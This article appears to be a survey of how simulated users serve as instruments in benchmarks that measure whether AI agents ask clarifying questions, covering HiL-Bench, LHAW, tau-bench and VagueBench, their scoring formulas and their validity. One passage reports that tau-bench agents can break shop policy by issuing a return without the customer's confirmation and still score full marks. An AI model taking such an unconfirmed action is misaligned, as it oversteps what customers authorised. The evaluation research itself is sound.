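# Simulated Users as Instruments for Measuring Whether AI Agents Ask for Clarification

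## How simulated users are used to test whether agents ask

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a database. People often leave out information when they give an agent a task. The agent can then search for it, ask the person, or guess, and a wrong guess may waste far more time than a question would take. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends thirty actions on the wrong table for a quarterly report before it turns out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step could have prevented the wasted work.

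In tests of whether agents ask for clarification, a second language model, or a program built around one, usually plays the person who set the task. Researchers call this a simulated user (some papers write "user simulator" or "user proxy"). It has information that the agent lacks, and its replies determine what the agent can gain by asking. The same agent can therefore score differently with a different simulated user.

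### Why a program takes the person's place

The most obvious reasons to simulate users are to save money and time. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play customers in a customer-service test and expected each person to take 35 to 40 minutes to finish four tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, reports that its simulated customer cost $0.23 per retail task. Larger tests would hardly be possible with people. For *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran four or five models three times on each of 285 tasks, and a user had to be available to answer questions in each of the nearly 4,000 runs.

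The other reason for using simulated users is repeatability. A program starts every run with the same instructions and no memory of earlier runs, whereas a person remembers a task after doing it once. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than forty times while checking the instructions for ambiguities. The simulated customer's wording still varied between runs, which they count as an advantage because it shows whether an agent's success depends on a particular phrasing.

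Researchers were testing dialogue systems with simulated users before large language models existed. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave a simulated user a goal and a stack of things still to say, and used it to train and test a system that recommended bars, hotels and restaurants. They used a simulated user because collecting human dialogues was slow and typically yielded about a thousand, but training needed about ten thousand.

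### One test run, from start to finish

A test can start with an office task that a capable agent can finish when given the full instructions, such as "move the third-quarter reports to the finance archive, delete the old copies but keep the signed ones, and notify the auditor". The test designer then removes four facts: which quarter, which archive, whether to keep signed copies, and whom to notify. The agent receives only "move the reports to the archive and delete the old copies". The task is now underspecified, and only the simulated user has the four missing facts, called hidden facts.

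Pu and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing which facts to remove from a task. A language model splits the full task into removable pieces and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how much its loss would hurt (criticality) and one for how easily an agent could work it out anyway (guessability). The pieces are ranked by priority, which is criticality multiplied by one minus guessability. The rule about signed copies would probably score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, giving it a priority of 1. If the file system held only one archive, the archive's name would be fully guessable, and its priority would fall to 0. The designer then deletes the chosen pieces or replaces them with vague phrases like "the file". Vague phrases can be harder for an agent than deletions, because the agent may confidently misread a vague phrase, whereas a missing detail might have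 prompted it to ask.

To check whether the removal worked, designers have agents attempt the shortened task several times with nobody to ask. If every attempt fails, the missing information was critical to the outcome; if all succeed in the same way, the agents could infer it. Every attempt may also reach the same wrong result, because the shortened text has become a complete task of its own. This happens when "users aged 18 to 34" is cut to "users", since nothing in the new request looks unfinished. The archive task runs the same risk with its fourth fact, because nobody reading the short version would suspect that someone had to be notified. A designer can fix this by leaving a clue, such as a notice in the reports folder requiring that a responsible person be told of every deletion, without naming that person. The gap is then a blocker, meaning a gap or contradiction that prevents correct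 completion and that the agent cannot resolve by itself. With that notice in place, and with several quarters and two archives on the disk, all four hidden facts are blockers.

The agent lists the folder and sees reports from several quarters. It can take the latest quarter and carry on, or use a tool to send the user a question. If it asks which quarter, the simulated user says the third. If it asks about something the designer never removed, such as the file format, the simulated user in *LHAW* tells it to use its best judgment. The agent then continues until it finishes or runs out of steps. Questions often come late. In the sessions that Gulati and colleagues recorded, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the run for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

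Tests score the result, and most tests of clarification also score the agent's questions. To score the result, a program checks whether the right files are in the right archive, whether the signed copies still exist, and whether the auditor has a message. Comparing scores across conditions shows how much asking helped. On one group of tasks in *LHAW*, which require the agent to combine many outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% with the full wording, 47% with facts removed and nobody to ask, and 78% with facts removed and a simulated user available. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and the first figure is 100% because Pu and colleagues picked only tasks that this model could solve. The agent could have recovered the remaining 22 points by asking, but did not.

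*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) mixes underspecified shopping requests with complete ones to reveal needless questions as well as failures to ask. Its simulated user is very simple. On an underspecified task, it answers any request for clarification with the full original goal. This can show whether the agent noticed that information was missing, but not whether its question was precise or vague. *AM-Bench* (2026) adapts 48 tasks with ambiguous or missing information and runs them under different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The same change of harness can raise one model's success and lower another's, so each result applies to a model in a particular harness.

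### Three ways to build the simulated user

The most restricted kind of simulated user is a matcher. The designer stores one answer for each blocker, and a language model judges only whether the agent's question targets a blocker. If it does, the agent receives the stored answer word for word. Otherwise, it receives a fixed phrase, which in *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is "irrelevant question". In the archive task, an agent that asked "Which quarter's reports do you mean?" would receive "the third quarter", and one that asked about the weather would receive the fixed phrase.

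A state machine allows more of a conversation. An ordinary program tracks what the user wants and what the agent has already learned, and determines what to disclose next. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) use the language model only to identify which requirement a question is about and to phrase what the program has authorised. The model does not see the hidden values when it identifies the requirement. The designer can therefore make one user forthcoming and another evasive by changing numbers in the program, without relying on a language model to play the role.

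The third construction gives a language model a written description of a person and a goal, and lets it play that person freely. Tau-bench, the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues, works this way. The agent serves a shop or an airline and has access to the company's database and written policy. The original release has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In one task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief, and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The model playing her (GPT-4 in the first version) is shown the conversation but none of the agent's database calls, and it writes each message afresh. When she ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the amount of a refund. The test has since gained a telecom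 domain, described in *J-tau* (2026), in which the customer also has tools and the agent must guide their use.

Tau-bench does not count the questions an agent asks, so an agent that guesses right scores the same as one that asks. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can break the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still receive full marks. Even so, much of what researchers know about simulated users comes from tau-bench. It combines a simulated user, an agent and an automatic score in one loop, which is one reason *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) chose it for a comparison with human users. Seshadri and colleagues also chose it for such a comparison.

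Many simulated users fall between these types. The one in *LHAW* is a language model that is given the full task and the removed pieces. It writes its own replies but is instructed to answer only questions about those pieces.

### Measures of asking

The simplest measure is the ask rate:

ask rate = runs with at least one clarifying question ÷ all runs

Gulati and colleagues gave three models a hundred sessions each on underspecified tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues report rates of 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models on a larger set of TheAgentCompany tasks. The models rank in the same order in both studies, but their rates differ widely even though the smaller task set came from the larger one, so an ask rate means little without knowing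 which test produced it.

The number of questions per run is also informative, but the average depends on which runs are included. Pu and colleagues average only over runs that contain a question, which gives 1.89 questions for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.18 for GPT-5.2 on their software-repair tasks. Because Gemini asked in 12% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 81%, the averages over all runs are about 0.2 and 1.0. The count also depends on what the agent is told about its user. Over 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive.

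Neither figure registers whether the questions were any good. On the tool-use tasks in *LHAW*, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, with fewer questions each time, yet access to the simulated user raised both models' success by the same 32 points. Two further measures deal with quality:

question precision = questions that target a real gap ÷ all questions asked

blocker recall = blockers that the questions resolve ÷ all blockers in the task

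An agent can push up either one at the expense of the other. It can ask a single safe question and have perfect precision, or ask about everything and have high recall. Ask-F1, which comes from HiL-Bench, the test by Trinh and colleagues, combines the two in a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks fifty questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%, and recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would have been 44%, even though 46 of the questions resolved nothing.

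In the archive task, suppose the agent asks which quarter is meant, where the reports should go, and what file format to use, and then deletes everything, including the signed copies. Two of its three questions address blockers, and two of the four blockers are resolved, so precision is 67%, recall is 50% and Ask-F1 is 57%. These scores assume that the simulated user accepts "Where should the reports go?" as a question about the archive. If it treats the wording as too broad and withholds the answer, precision falls to 33%, recall to 25% and Ask-F1 to 29%.

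## What such a test can be valid for

A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) likens this distinction to the one between precision and accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score and still cover too little of the ability in question.

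In the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues, a repeatable result with a simulated customer was a poor guide to what happened with people. The researchers picked three tau-bench tasks that a GPT-4o agent had failed in all five runs with the simulated customer. When people in the United States played the customer, the same agent succeeded on those tasks 30.8% of the time. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the researchers chose these tasks for their failures, and an agent with a true success rate of 30.8% on a task has a 16% chance of failing it five times in a row.

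Repeating a test with one simulated user also doesn't show how the agent would score with another. Seshadri and colleagues' agent solved 67.8% of the retail tasks when GPT-4o played the customer, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points over three runs, but 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) therefore treats the simulated user as part of the measuring instrument, whose behaviour affects the result.

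### Three claims and their premises

A test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues in which evaluators start from the claim and then determine what evidence it needs. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, similarly draw on clinical trial guidelines to recommend defining the quantity to estimate before estimating it. They show that without this step, common evaluation methods can rank models incorrectly with high probability, even when the models differ widely.

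A clarification test can support three kinds of claim. A descriptive claim is about behavior in the test, for example that an agent asks for clarification in 52% of runs with a particular simulated user. A comparative claim is that agent A is better at asking than agent B. A predictive claim is that the agent will ask real users in 52% of cases. The descriptive claim requires only enough runs and a full account of the set-up. The other two also depend on further assumptions, and different faults in the test violate different assumptions.

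| Premise | A fault that breaks it | Descriptive claim | Comparative claim | Predictive claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated user follows its instructions | It gives away a hidden fact before any question | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| The instructions describe the relevant users | Every simulated customer is patient and knows every order number | Not needed | Needed if "better" means better with people | Needed |
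| The agent treats the simulated user as it would a person | The agent asks more freely because nobody's time is at stake | Not needed | Needed if "better" means better with people | Needed |
| The measure captures good asking | A sensible question counts as irrelevant | Not needed | Needed | Needed for quality, not for a bare ask rate |

All three claims also depend on the tasks. The same models had very different ask rates in two studies that drew on TheAgentCompany, so a predictive claim needs tasks like those people give agents.

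The premise about following instructions concerns contract fidelity, which is how far a simulated user obeys the instructions the test gave it. The premise about describing real users concerns behavioural fidelity, which is how far it behaves as real users do. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measure contract fidelity and state that it is not a measure of realism. A simulated customer told to wait for questions breaks its contract if it opens with its phone number, though some real customers would do the same. HiL-Bench's fixed answerer keeps its contract when it replies "irrelevant question" to a polite but broad request, though no real colleague would answer that way. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) warns that a conversation can seem more natural and still be invalid because the simulated user left out a request or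 supplied a fact that the original user never gave.

Behavioural fidelity also depends on which people the simulated user is meant to represent. Seshadri and colleagues compared the agent's success with simulated customers to its success with human customers at six levels of task difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the simulated user was the same for both groups.

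Little evidence exists on whether agents treat simulated users as they would people. In the same study, 51.8% of the agent's turns contained a question when it talked to simulated customers, and 56.3% when it talked to people. The difference is small, but the figures count every kind of question, not only requests for missing information. The people also asked questions in only 9.8% of their turns, against 18.8% for the simulated customers, so the agent may have been reacting to different messages rather than to a different kind of partner. A cleaner experiment would keep the messages the same and change only what the agent believes about the sender. Pu and colleagues did something similar when they described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a busy executive, which more than halved its questions. Both of their users were simulated, but the result shows that an agent's beliefs about the user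 can greatly affect how many questions it asks.

The last premise concerns the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term content validity for whether an evaluation covers the full scope of an ability or only an easily measurable part. Ask-F1 measures whether an agent's questions match the stored blockers, but it also depends on how the agent divides those questions among messages. Trinh and colleagues match each message to at most one blocker, to keep the blockers independent. If an agent in the archive task put all four of its questions into one message and never followed up, it would have perfect precision, 25% recall and an Ask-F1 of 40%. Sending the same questions in four separate messages would score 100%, though many people would prefer the single message.

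A comparison of agents can still be valid despite some faults in the simulated user if they affect all agents equally, but faults that favour one agent can distort it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, instructed a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but the quality checks from three earlier studies did not detect it. Simulated users can also apply unequal standards without such an instruction. In one pair of unmodified runs, a simulated user asked for a logo and a banner. It called both agents' results "perfect", although one agent delivered image files and the other delivered only prompts for creating the images elsewhere.

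### Where the simulated user enters the numbers

Some measures of asking depend on the simulated user's replies much more than others. To see why, the average number of questions can be split into parts:

expected number of questions = P(at least 1) + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + …

Here P(at least 2) is the probability that a run contains two or more questions. The formula works because a run with three questions is counted three times, once each among the runs with at least one, at least two, and at least three questions. Suppose an agent has ten runs and asks no questions in four of them, one question in three, two questions in two, and three questions in one. That makes ten questions, or 1.0 per run. The proportions of runs with at least one, at least two, and at least three questions are 0.6, 0.3, and 0.1, which also add up to 1.0.

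The first term, P(at least 1), is the ask rate. It depends on the agent, the opening request, the files and tools, what the designer tells the agent about the user, and anything the user volunteers before the first question. Every later term also depends on the user's replies. A vague answer may prompt a second question, a complete one may make it unnecessary, and a refusal may lead the agent to rephrase or give up.

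HiL-Bench and LHAW both use a task-first design, in which the agent receives a written task and the simulated user stays silent until the agent asks something. Until then, the agent sees the same things whichever simulated user is waiting to answer. Replacing the simulated user therefore cannot change the ask rate, except by chance, as long as the agent's instructions stay the same. If two simulated users consistently produce different ask rates in such a test, the designer should look for a difference in what the agent received at the start.

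Unlike the ask rate, the average number of questions includes questions asked after the agent received a reply, so the simulated user's replies can affect it. How much they can affect it depends on what share of an agent's questions were the first in their run. That share equals one divided by the average number of questions in runs that contain any. On the software-repair tasks in LHAW, it is 85% for GPT-5.2 and 53% for Gemini 3 Pro.

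In HiL-Bench, the simulated user's replies can affect the question count much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task. At most one question per run came before any reply, so at least 5.6 of the 6.6, or 85%, came after one. Only 36% of Gemini's questions targeted a blocker, so most of the replies were the fixed refusal. If the simulated user had explained what was wrong with a question, Gemini might have asked fewer questions, or more. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only 1.0 question per database task, so its count may depend much less on the replies. Comparing the two counts therefore partly measures how Gemini responds to being refused.

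Question precision and blocker recall depend on the simulated user from the first question, because it determines whether that question hits a blocker, as with "Where should the reports go?" in the archive task. Recall also depends on factors unrelated to the simulated user. Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when Trinh and colleagues removed its tools for inspecting the database but kept the same answerer, because many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work.

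The ask rate is no longer protected from the simulated user's behavior when that user opens the conversation. In tau-bench, the simulated customer writes the first message, so two models playing the same customer can give the agent different opening requests. One of Jain and Sandhu's simulated customers volunteered its name and phone number in the first message, so the agent had no reason to ask for them. This is premature disclosure, in which the simulated user gives a hidden fact before the agent asks for it. In successful runs, Jain and Sandhu's agent asked 0.26 fewer questions on average when the user disclosed too much. The effect on the ask rate remains unknown because that average doesn't distinguish between skipping the only question and asking fewer follow-ups.

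A designer can restore some of the protection by fixing the opening message. Zhou and colleagues replay real work sessions and begin each replay with the original user's message and files, so the agent starts from the same request whichever model plays the user. However, the simulated user keeps writing whether or not the agent asks anything, and the sessions are long, with a median of 7 user messages in the shorter set and 26 in the longer set. An agent that asks its first question after the fifth message has already read four messages from the simulated user. In such conversations, the protected figure is the share of runs in which the agent asks before the user's second message, which can be much lower than the ask rate for the whole conversation.

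The ask rate is therefore the most robust of these measures in a task-first test. But it ignores the quality of the questions, so it cannot support a claim that one agent asks better questions than another.

### A standard stimulus or a realistic partner

Some researchers want a simulated user to be a standard stimulus that isolates the agent's judgement, while others want a realistic partner that predicts how the agent will behave with people.

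One argument for a standard stimulus is that it makes comparisons between agents fairer. A simulated user that improvises may give one agent a full answer and another a vague one when both ask the same thing, which affects their scores. Trinh and colleagues use stored answers for this reason. They also use a frozen model with public weights so that other researchers can repeat the test years later. In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2023) consider studies with people a poor basis for comparing today's system with one built next year, because people learn from a first attempt.

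Balog and Zhai also argue that comparing systems demands less of a simulated user than measuring how useful each system is. They give the example of search engines, which researchers test on collections where assessors have judged the relevance of only some documents. The missing judgments have little effect on which engine scores higher. By the same reasoning, a crude simulated user could rank agents correctly even if none of the percentages it produced applied to real users.

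The case for a realistic partner is that the value of a question depends on who answers it. If the user replies at once, never misunderstands and never gets annoyed, the only penalty for an extra question is what the scoring formula deducts. This matters more when developers train agents on such tests. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that matched a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each question that matched none or asked again about a resolved one. The model improved on new tasks, but the same answerer judged its questions there, so the result does not show whether people would find them better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* makes the general point that success with a simulated user shows only that an agent can handle that user's choices, such as when to share information and how to react to mistakes. If several simulated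 users give the same result, it is less likely to depend on one model or prompt, but they may all differ from people in the same way.

Search research also gives this side some support. Balog and Zhai themselves report studies from 2000 and 2001 in which systems that scored better on fixed test collections did not improve results for real users. An imperfect test can therefore preserve the ranking of systems even when that ranking means little in practice.

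Much of the disagreement is over whether a simplified user disadvantages all agents equally. HiL-Bench gives some reason to doubt that it does. Trinh and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's low precision on database tasks to broad or poorly targeted questions. A human colleague would probably have answered some of the broad ones, which could have raised Gemini's score considerably. Human answers would have helped GPT-5.3 Codex less, because it rarely asked anything. Nobody has run these tasks with human answerers, so it is not known whether the agents would rank differently.

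Making the simulated user more realistic does not guarantee a better comparison either. Sun et al. (2022), in *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, already tested realism and the ability to tell systems apart as separate properties. Zhou and colleagues used six simulated users to rank nine agents and compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The simulated user from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, came closest, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 (1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship). One built on Claude Sonnet 5 reached only 0.44, although it resembled real users more closely on both of the study's fidelity scores. That is a difference of only four pairs of agents, since nine agents form 36 pairs and the two simulated users put 6 and 10 of them in the wrong order. The rankings also reflect user satisfaction, not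 the quality of the agents' questions.

In search, the two properties are more closely linked. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compares how far down a list of results simulated and real searchers click. The larger the difference, the less the simulated searchers agreed with a reference ranking of search systems (correlation −0.43 over 48 cases). Realism seems to help, but this correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. Clicking on results is also much simpler than answering questions.

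A standard design can therefore support descriptive claims and narrow comparative ones, such as that agent A's questions hit the stored blockers more often than agent B's under the same answering rule. It may also support one prediction, which is how often an agent would ask real users for clarification. In a task-first test, the agent decides whether to ask its first question before it sees any reply, so a more realistic simulated user would not change the ask rate. If the designer uses requests that real people wrote and describes the user accurately, a simple matcher should predict the ask rate as well as an elaborate role-player, assuming the agent would treat a person the same way.

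A test can predict follow-up questions, resolved blockers or final success only if the simulated user is realistic, which the designer has to check against people from the relevant group. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people complete only a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers would then report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same.

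## Which questions the simulated user answers and which it refuses

A simulated user can withhold a hidden fact for two reasons. It may fail to match the agent's question to that fact, for example by treating "Where should the reports go?" as too broad to be a question about the archive. Or it may match the question correctly but decline to answer, because the designer told it to play someone busy, vague or uncooperative. The agent's best next step depends on the reason. A clearer question can solve the first problem, but a person who has refused to answer may want the agent to get on with the work.

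### A registry of blockers and a matcher

HiL-Bench has one of the strictest rules for which questions the simulated user answers. Trinh and colleagues built it from 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. The tasks contain 1,131 blockers, an average of 3.8 per task. Each blocker has a registry entry that lists its identifier, its type, a description of the gap, the resolution (the exact value or clarification the agent needs), and trigger questions, which are different ways an agent might ask about the gap.

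One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The resolution would be a number of seconds, and the trigger questions might include "What is the longest a quick stop can last?" This blocker is a missing value, as are 42% of all blockers. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools in which the schools listed are in the south.

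When the agent sends a question, the language model Llama-3.3-70B compares it with the descriptions and trigger questions for that task. The model then chooses between the stored resolution and the words "irrelevant question", rather than writing its own reply.

The people who wrote the blockers also had to make guessing useless. They could not use a value like port 8080, which an experienced developer would try first, and resolving one blocker could not reveal the resolution of another. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models solved it in at most 5% of attempts without asking and at least one model solved it in close to 90% of attempts when given every resolution. An agent therefore has to get an answer about every blocker to finish a task, so the matcher affects the agent's final success as well as its question scores.

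The table shows results for four leading models of April 2026. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The number of refused questions is the number asked multiplied by the share that hit no blocker.

| Tasks and model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when the agent must ask | Questions per task | Refused per task | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
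| Database: GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 4.3 | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 2.1 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
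| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 3.5 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

All four agents finish far fewer tasks when they have to ask for the missing facts. The two GPT models ask fewer than two questions per task, although a task has nearly four blockers, so most of their failures begin before there is a question for the matcher to check. Agents that ask better questions also don't always solve more tasks. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest Ask-F1 of the four but solves the most, though only about 14 of 150, against 2 for GPT-5.4. Trinh and colleagues also tested some newer models. Of these, GPT-5.5 did best on the software tasks, solving 32% of them, and it solved 27% of the database tasks.

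### How much of the score comes from the matcher

To check the matcher, Trinh and colleagues had two people label agents' questions as relevant or irrelevant to each blocker, with a third person settling disagreements. Of the questions the matcher accepted, 97% were labeled relevant, and it accepted 91% of all the questions labeled relevant. If it accepted fewer than 80% of the relevant questions for a task, the researchers added trigger questions until it accepted more than 85%.

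Trinh and colleagues say they aimed for a higher figure on the first measure because rejecting a valid question does more damage than accepting a poor one. But the first measure counts wrongly accepted questions, and wrong rejections show up in the second, which is the weaker of the two.

The rejections matter because an agent needs every answer. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks one good question about each. If the matcher accepts each question with probability 0.91, independently of the others, the agent gets all four answers with probability 0.91⁴, or 69%. On a task at the 85% floor, the probability is 52%. The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still counts against its precision.

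These errors are too small to explain the results in the table. They would lower a perfect agent's recall on its first round of questions by about 9 points, whereas the best agent falls 39 points short. They also don't change precision much. If the error rates were the same for every agent, the true share of relevant questions would be the measured share multiplied by 0.97 ÷ 0.91, which would raise Claude's 54% on database tasks to 58%.

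The definition of a relevant question could matter more. HiL-Bench treats a question as irrelevant if it addresses the general topic without isolating a specific gap, but it accepts a question that only partly overlaps with a blocker if a helpful person would naturally give the resolution in reply. Many ordinary questions fall between these two rules. In the validation, the matcher usually agreed with human relevance labels, but Trinh and colleagues give no separate figures for broad questions, where the rules are hardest to apply.

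Such cases could change how Gemini compares with Claude. On the database tasks, both resolve about 2.4 blockers per task, and nearly all of the difference in their Ask-F1 comes from refused questions. If a looser matcher counted a little under a third of Gemini's refused questions as relevant, even though they resolved nothing new, Gemini would match Claude's current Ask-F1 of 57.5%. If it accepted the same share of Claude's refused questions, Claude would rise to about 65% and stay ahead. The comparison therefore depends on how many of each model's refused questions were reasonable, which can't be determined from the published scores.

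Question precision and blocker recall therefore depend partly on the matcher. A precision of 54% means only that the matcher accepted 54% of the agent's questions under these rules.

### Other rules, and other ways of declining

In LHAW, GPT-4.1 plays the user and writes its own replies. When the agent asks about a removed piece of the task, the simulated user supplies the exact missing values. Pu and colleagues describe it as telling the agent to use its best judgement on everything else, but the prompt they print for the tool-use tasks instructs it to say that it isn't sure or can't remember.

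VagueBench, introduced in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), uses a third set of rules. It tests chat assistants, which have no files or tools to explore. Zhang, Bao and colleagues took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed parts of them. One full request is for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto, suitable for a business dinner, at about $120 a person and preferably with a private room. The assistant sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". A language model plays the user and has the rest as a list of hidden details, each with keywords and a reply. It matches questions to these details by meaning, so "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" counts as a question about the budget even if those words are not among the keywords.

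The three tests treat similar messages quite differently:

| The agent's message | HiL-Bench | LHAW | VagueBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks precisely about one hidden fact | Gives the stored answer | Gives the exact value in its own words | Gives the value in a short reply |
| Asks precisely about several hidden facts | Answers one | Answers every part it can | Answers every part that matches |
| Asks a broad question | "Irrelevant question" | Leaves it to the language model | Gives only details that match precisely |
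| Asks about something the designer never removed | "Irrelevant question" | Says to use best judgement, or that it can't remember | Picks an evasive reply at random |

The difference in the second row has a large effect on agents that tend to combine questions. When Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions, it flagged poor question quality in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any question. The most common fault across models was packing several questions into one message. LHAW's simulated user answers every part of such a message, so combining questions does GPT-5.2 little harm there. HiL-Bench's simulated user would give only one fact in reply, and the agent would have to work out that the others were still available.

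VagueBench measures an assistant's efficiency as the number of hidden details it recovers per turn of questioning, so the answering rule directly affects the score. If an assistant asks "Which city, and what is the occasion?" and both details are hidden, it recovers two details in one turn. Under HiL-Bench's rule, the same question would recover only one, and the assistant's efficiency would be half as high. Zhang and colleagues had the simulated user release all matching details so that it would not artificially lower the score.

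The wording of a refusal may matter too. "Irrelevant question" suggests that the subject doesn't affect the task, which is misleading if the agent asked about a real blocker too broadly. "I can't remember" leaves the question open and may encourage a cautious agent to choose an action it can undo. "Use your best judgement" permits the agent to guess. In the archive task, an agent might ask, "Is there anything I should know before I delete the old copies?" If the simulated user considers this too broad and tells the agent to use its judgement, the agent may reasonably delete everything, including the signed copies. The test would then record a failure that the reply helped to cause.

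VagueBench draws its evasive replies at random from a list that includes "I haven't decided yet", "no particular preference" and "you decide for me". The first might lead an assistant to return to the subject later, while the other two give it a reason to drop it. Two assistants that ask the same unmatched question can therefore get replies that encourage different next steps. None of the three tests varies the wording of refusals while keeping the questions the same, so nobody knows how often a refusal causes an assistant to guess.

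These rules can't explain why models rarely ask questions in VagueBench, because Zhang and colleagues classify the assistant's first output as a question or an answer before the simulated user replies. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. Ask rates in LHAW are often much higher, but Pu and colleagues tell their agents that the task may be missing critical information and that they should use the question tool to get it. An instruction that encouraged questions also raised the ask rate in VagueBench. Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 2.0% to 47.2% on the vaguest requests, but it also rose from 1.6% to 42.8% on complete ones.

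The answering rule matters more when developers use it for training. Zhang and colleagues had a strong language model, which could see the hidden details, propose several questions for each point in a conversation. The simulated user replied to each one. Questions that brought out new details or led towards a more complete final answer earned a higher reward than questions that got an evasive reply. After training on these examples, Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on 91.2% of the vaguest requests and only 5.2% of the complete ones. On the vaguest requests, the score for how well its final answers covered the user's needs rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

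The trained model clearly learned when to ask, since it asked nothing about most requests that were already complete. The evidence that it learned what to ask is weaker, because the simulated user followed the same rules for releasing information during training and testing. Zhang and colleagues expect the measured gains to be an upper bound on the gains with real users, who give partial answers, change the subject or decline to elaborate.

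### Which facts the user could supply at all

A simulated user can only give facts that the designer wrote down. In LHAW and VagueBench, these are the details in the complete request that are missing from the shortened one. If an agent asks a sensible question about something in neither version, the simulated user has no answer.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how often this happens in software engineering. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 real bug reports to leave out certain kinds of information, such as error messages or the software version. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano then wrote clarifying questions about the shortened reports. GPT-5 also judged whether the full report contained the answer to each question, using the report as a proxy for what the person who filed it would know.

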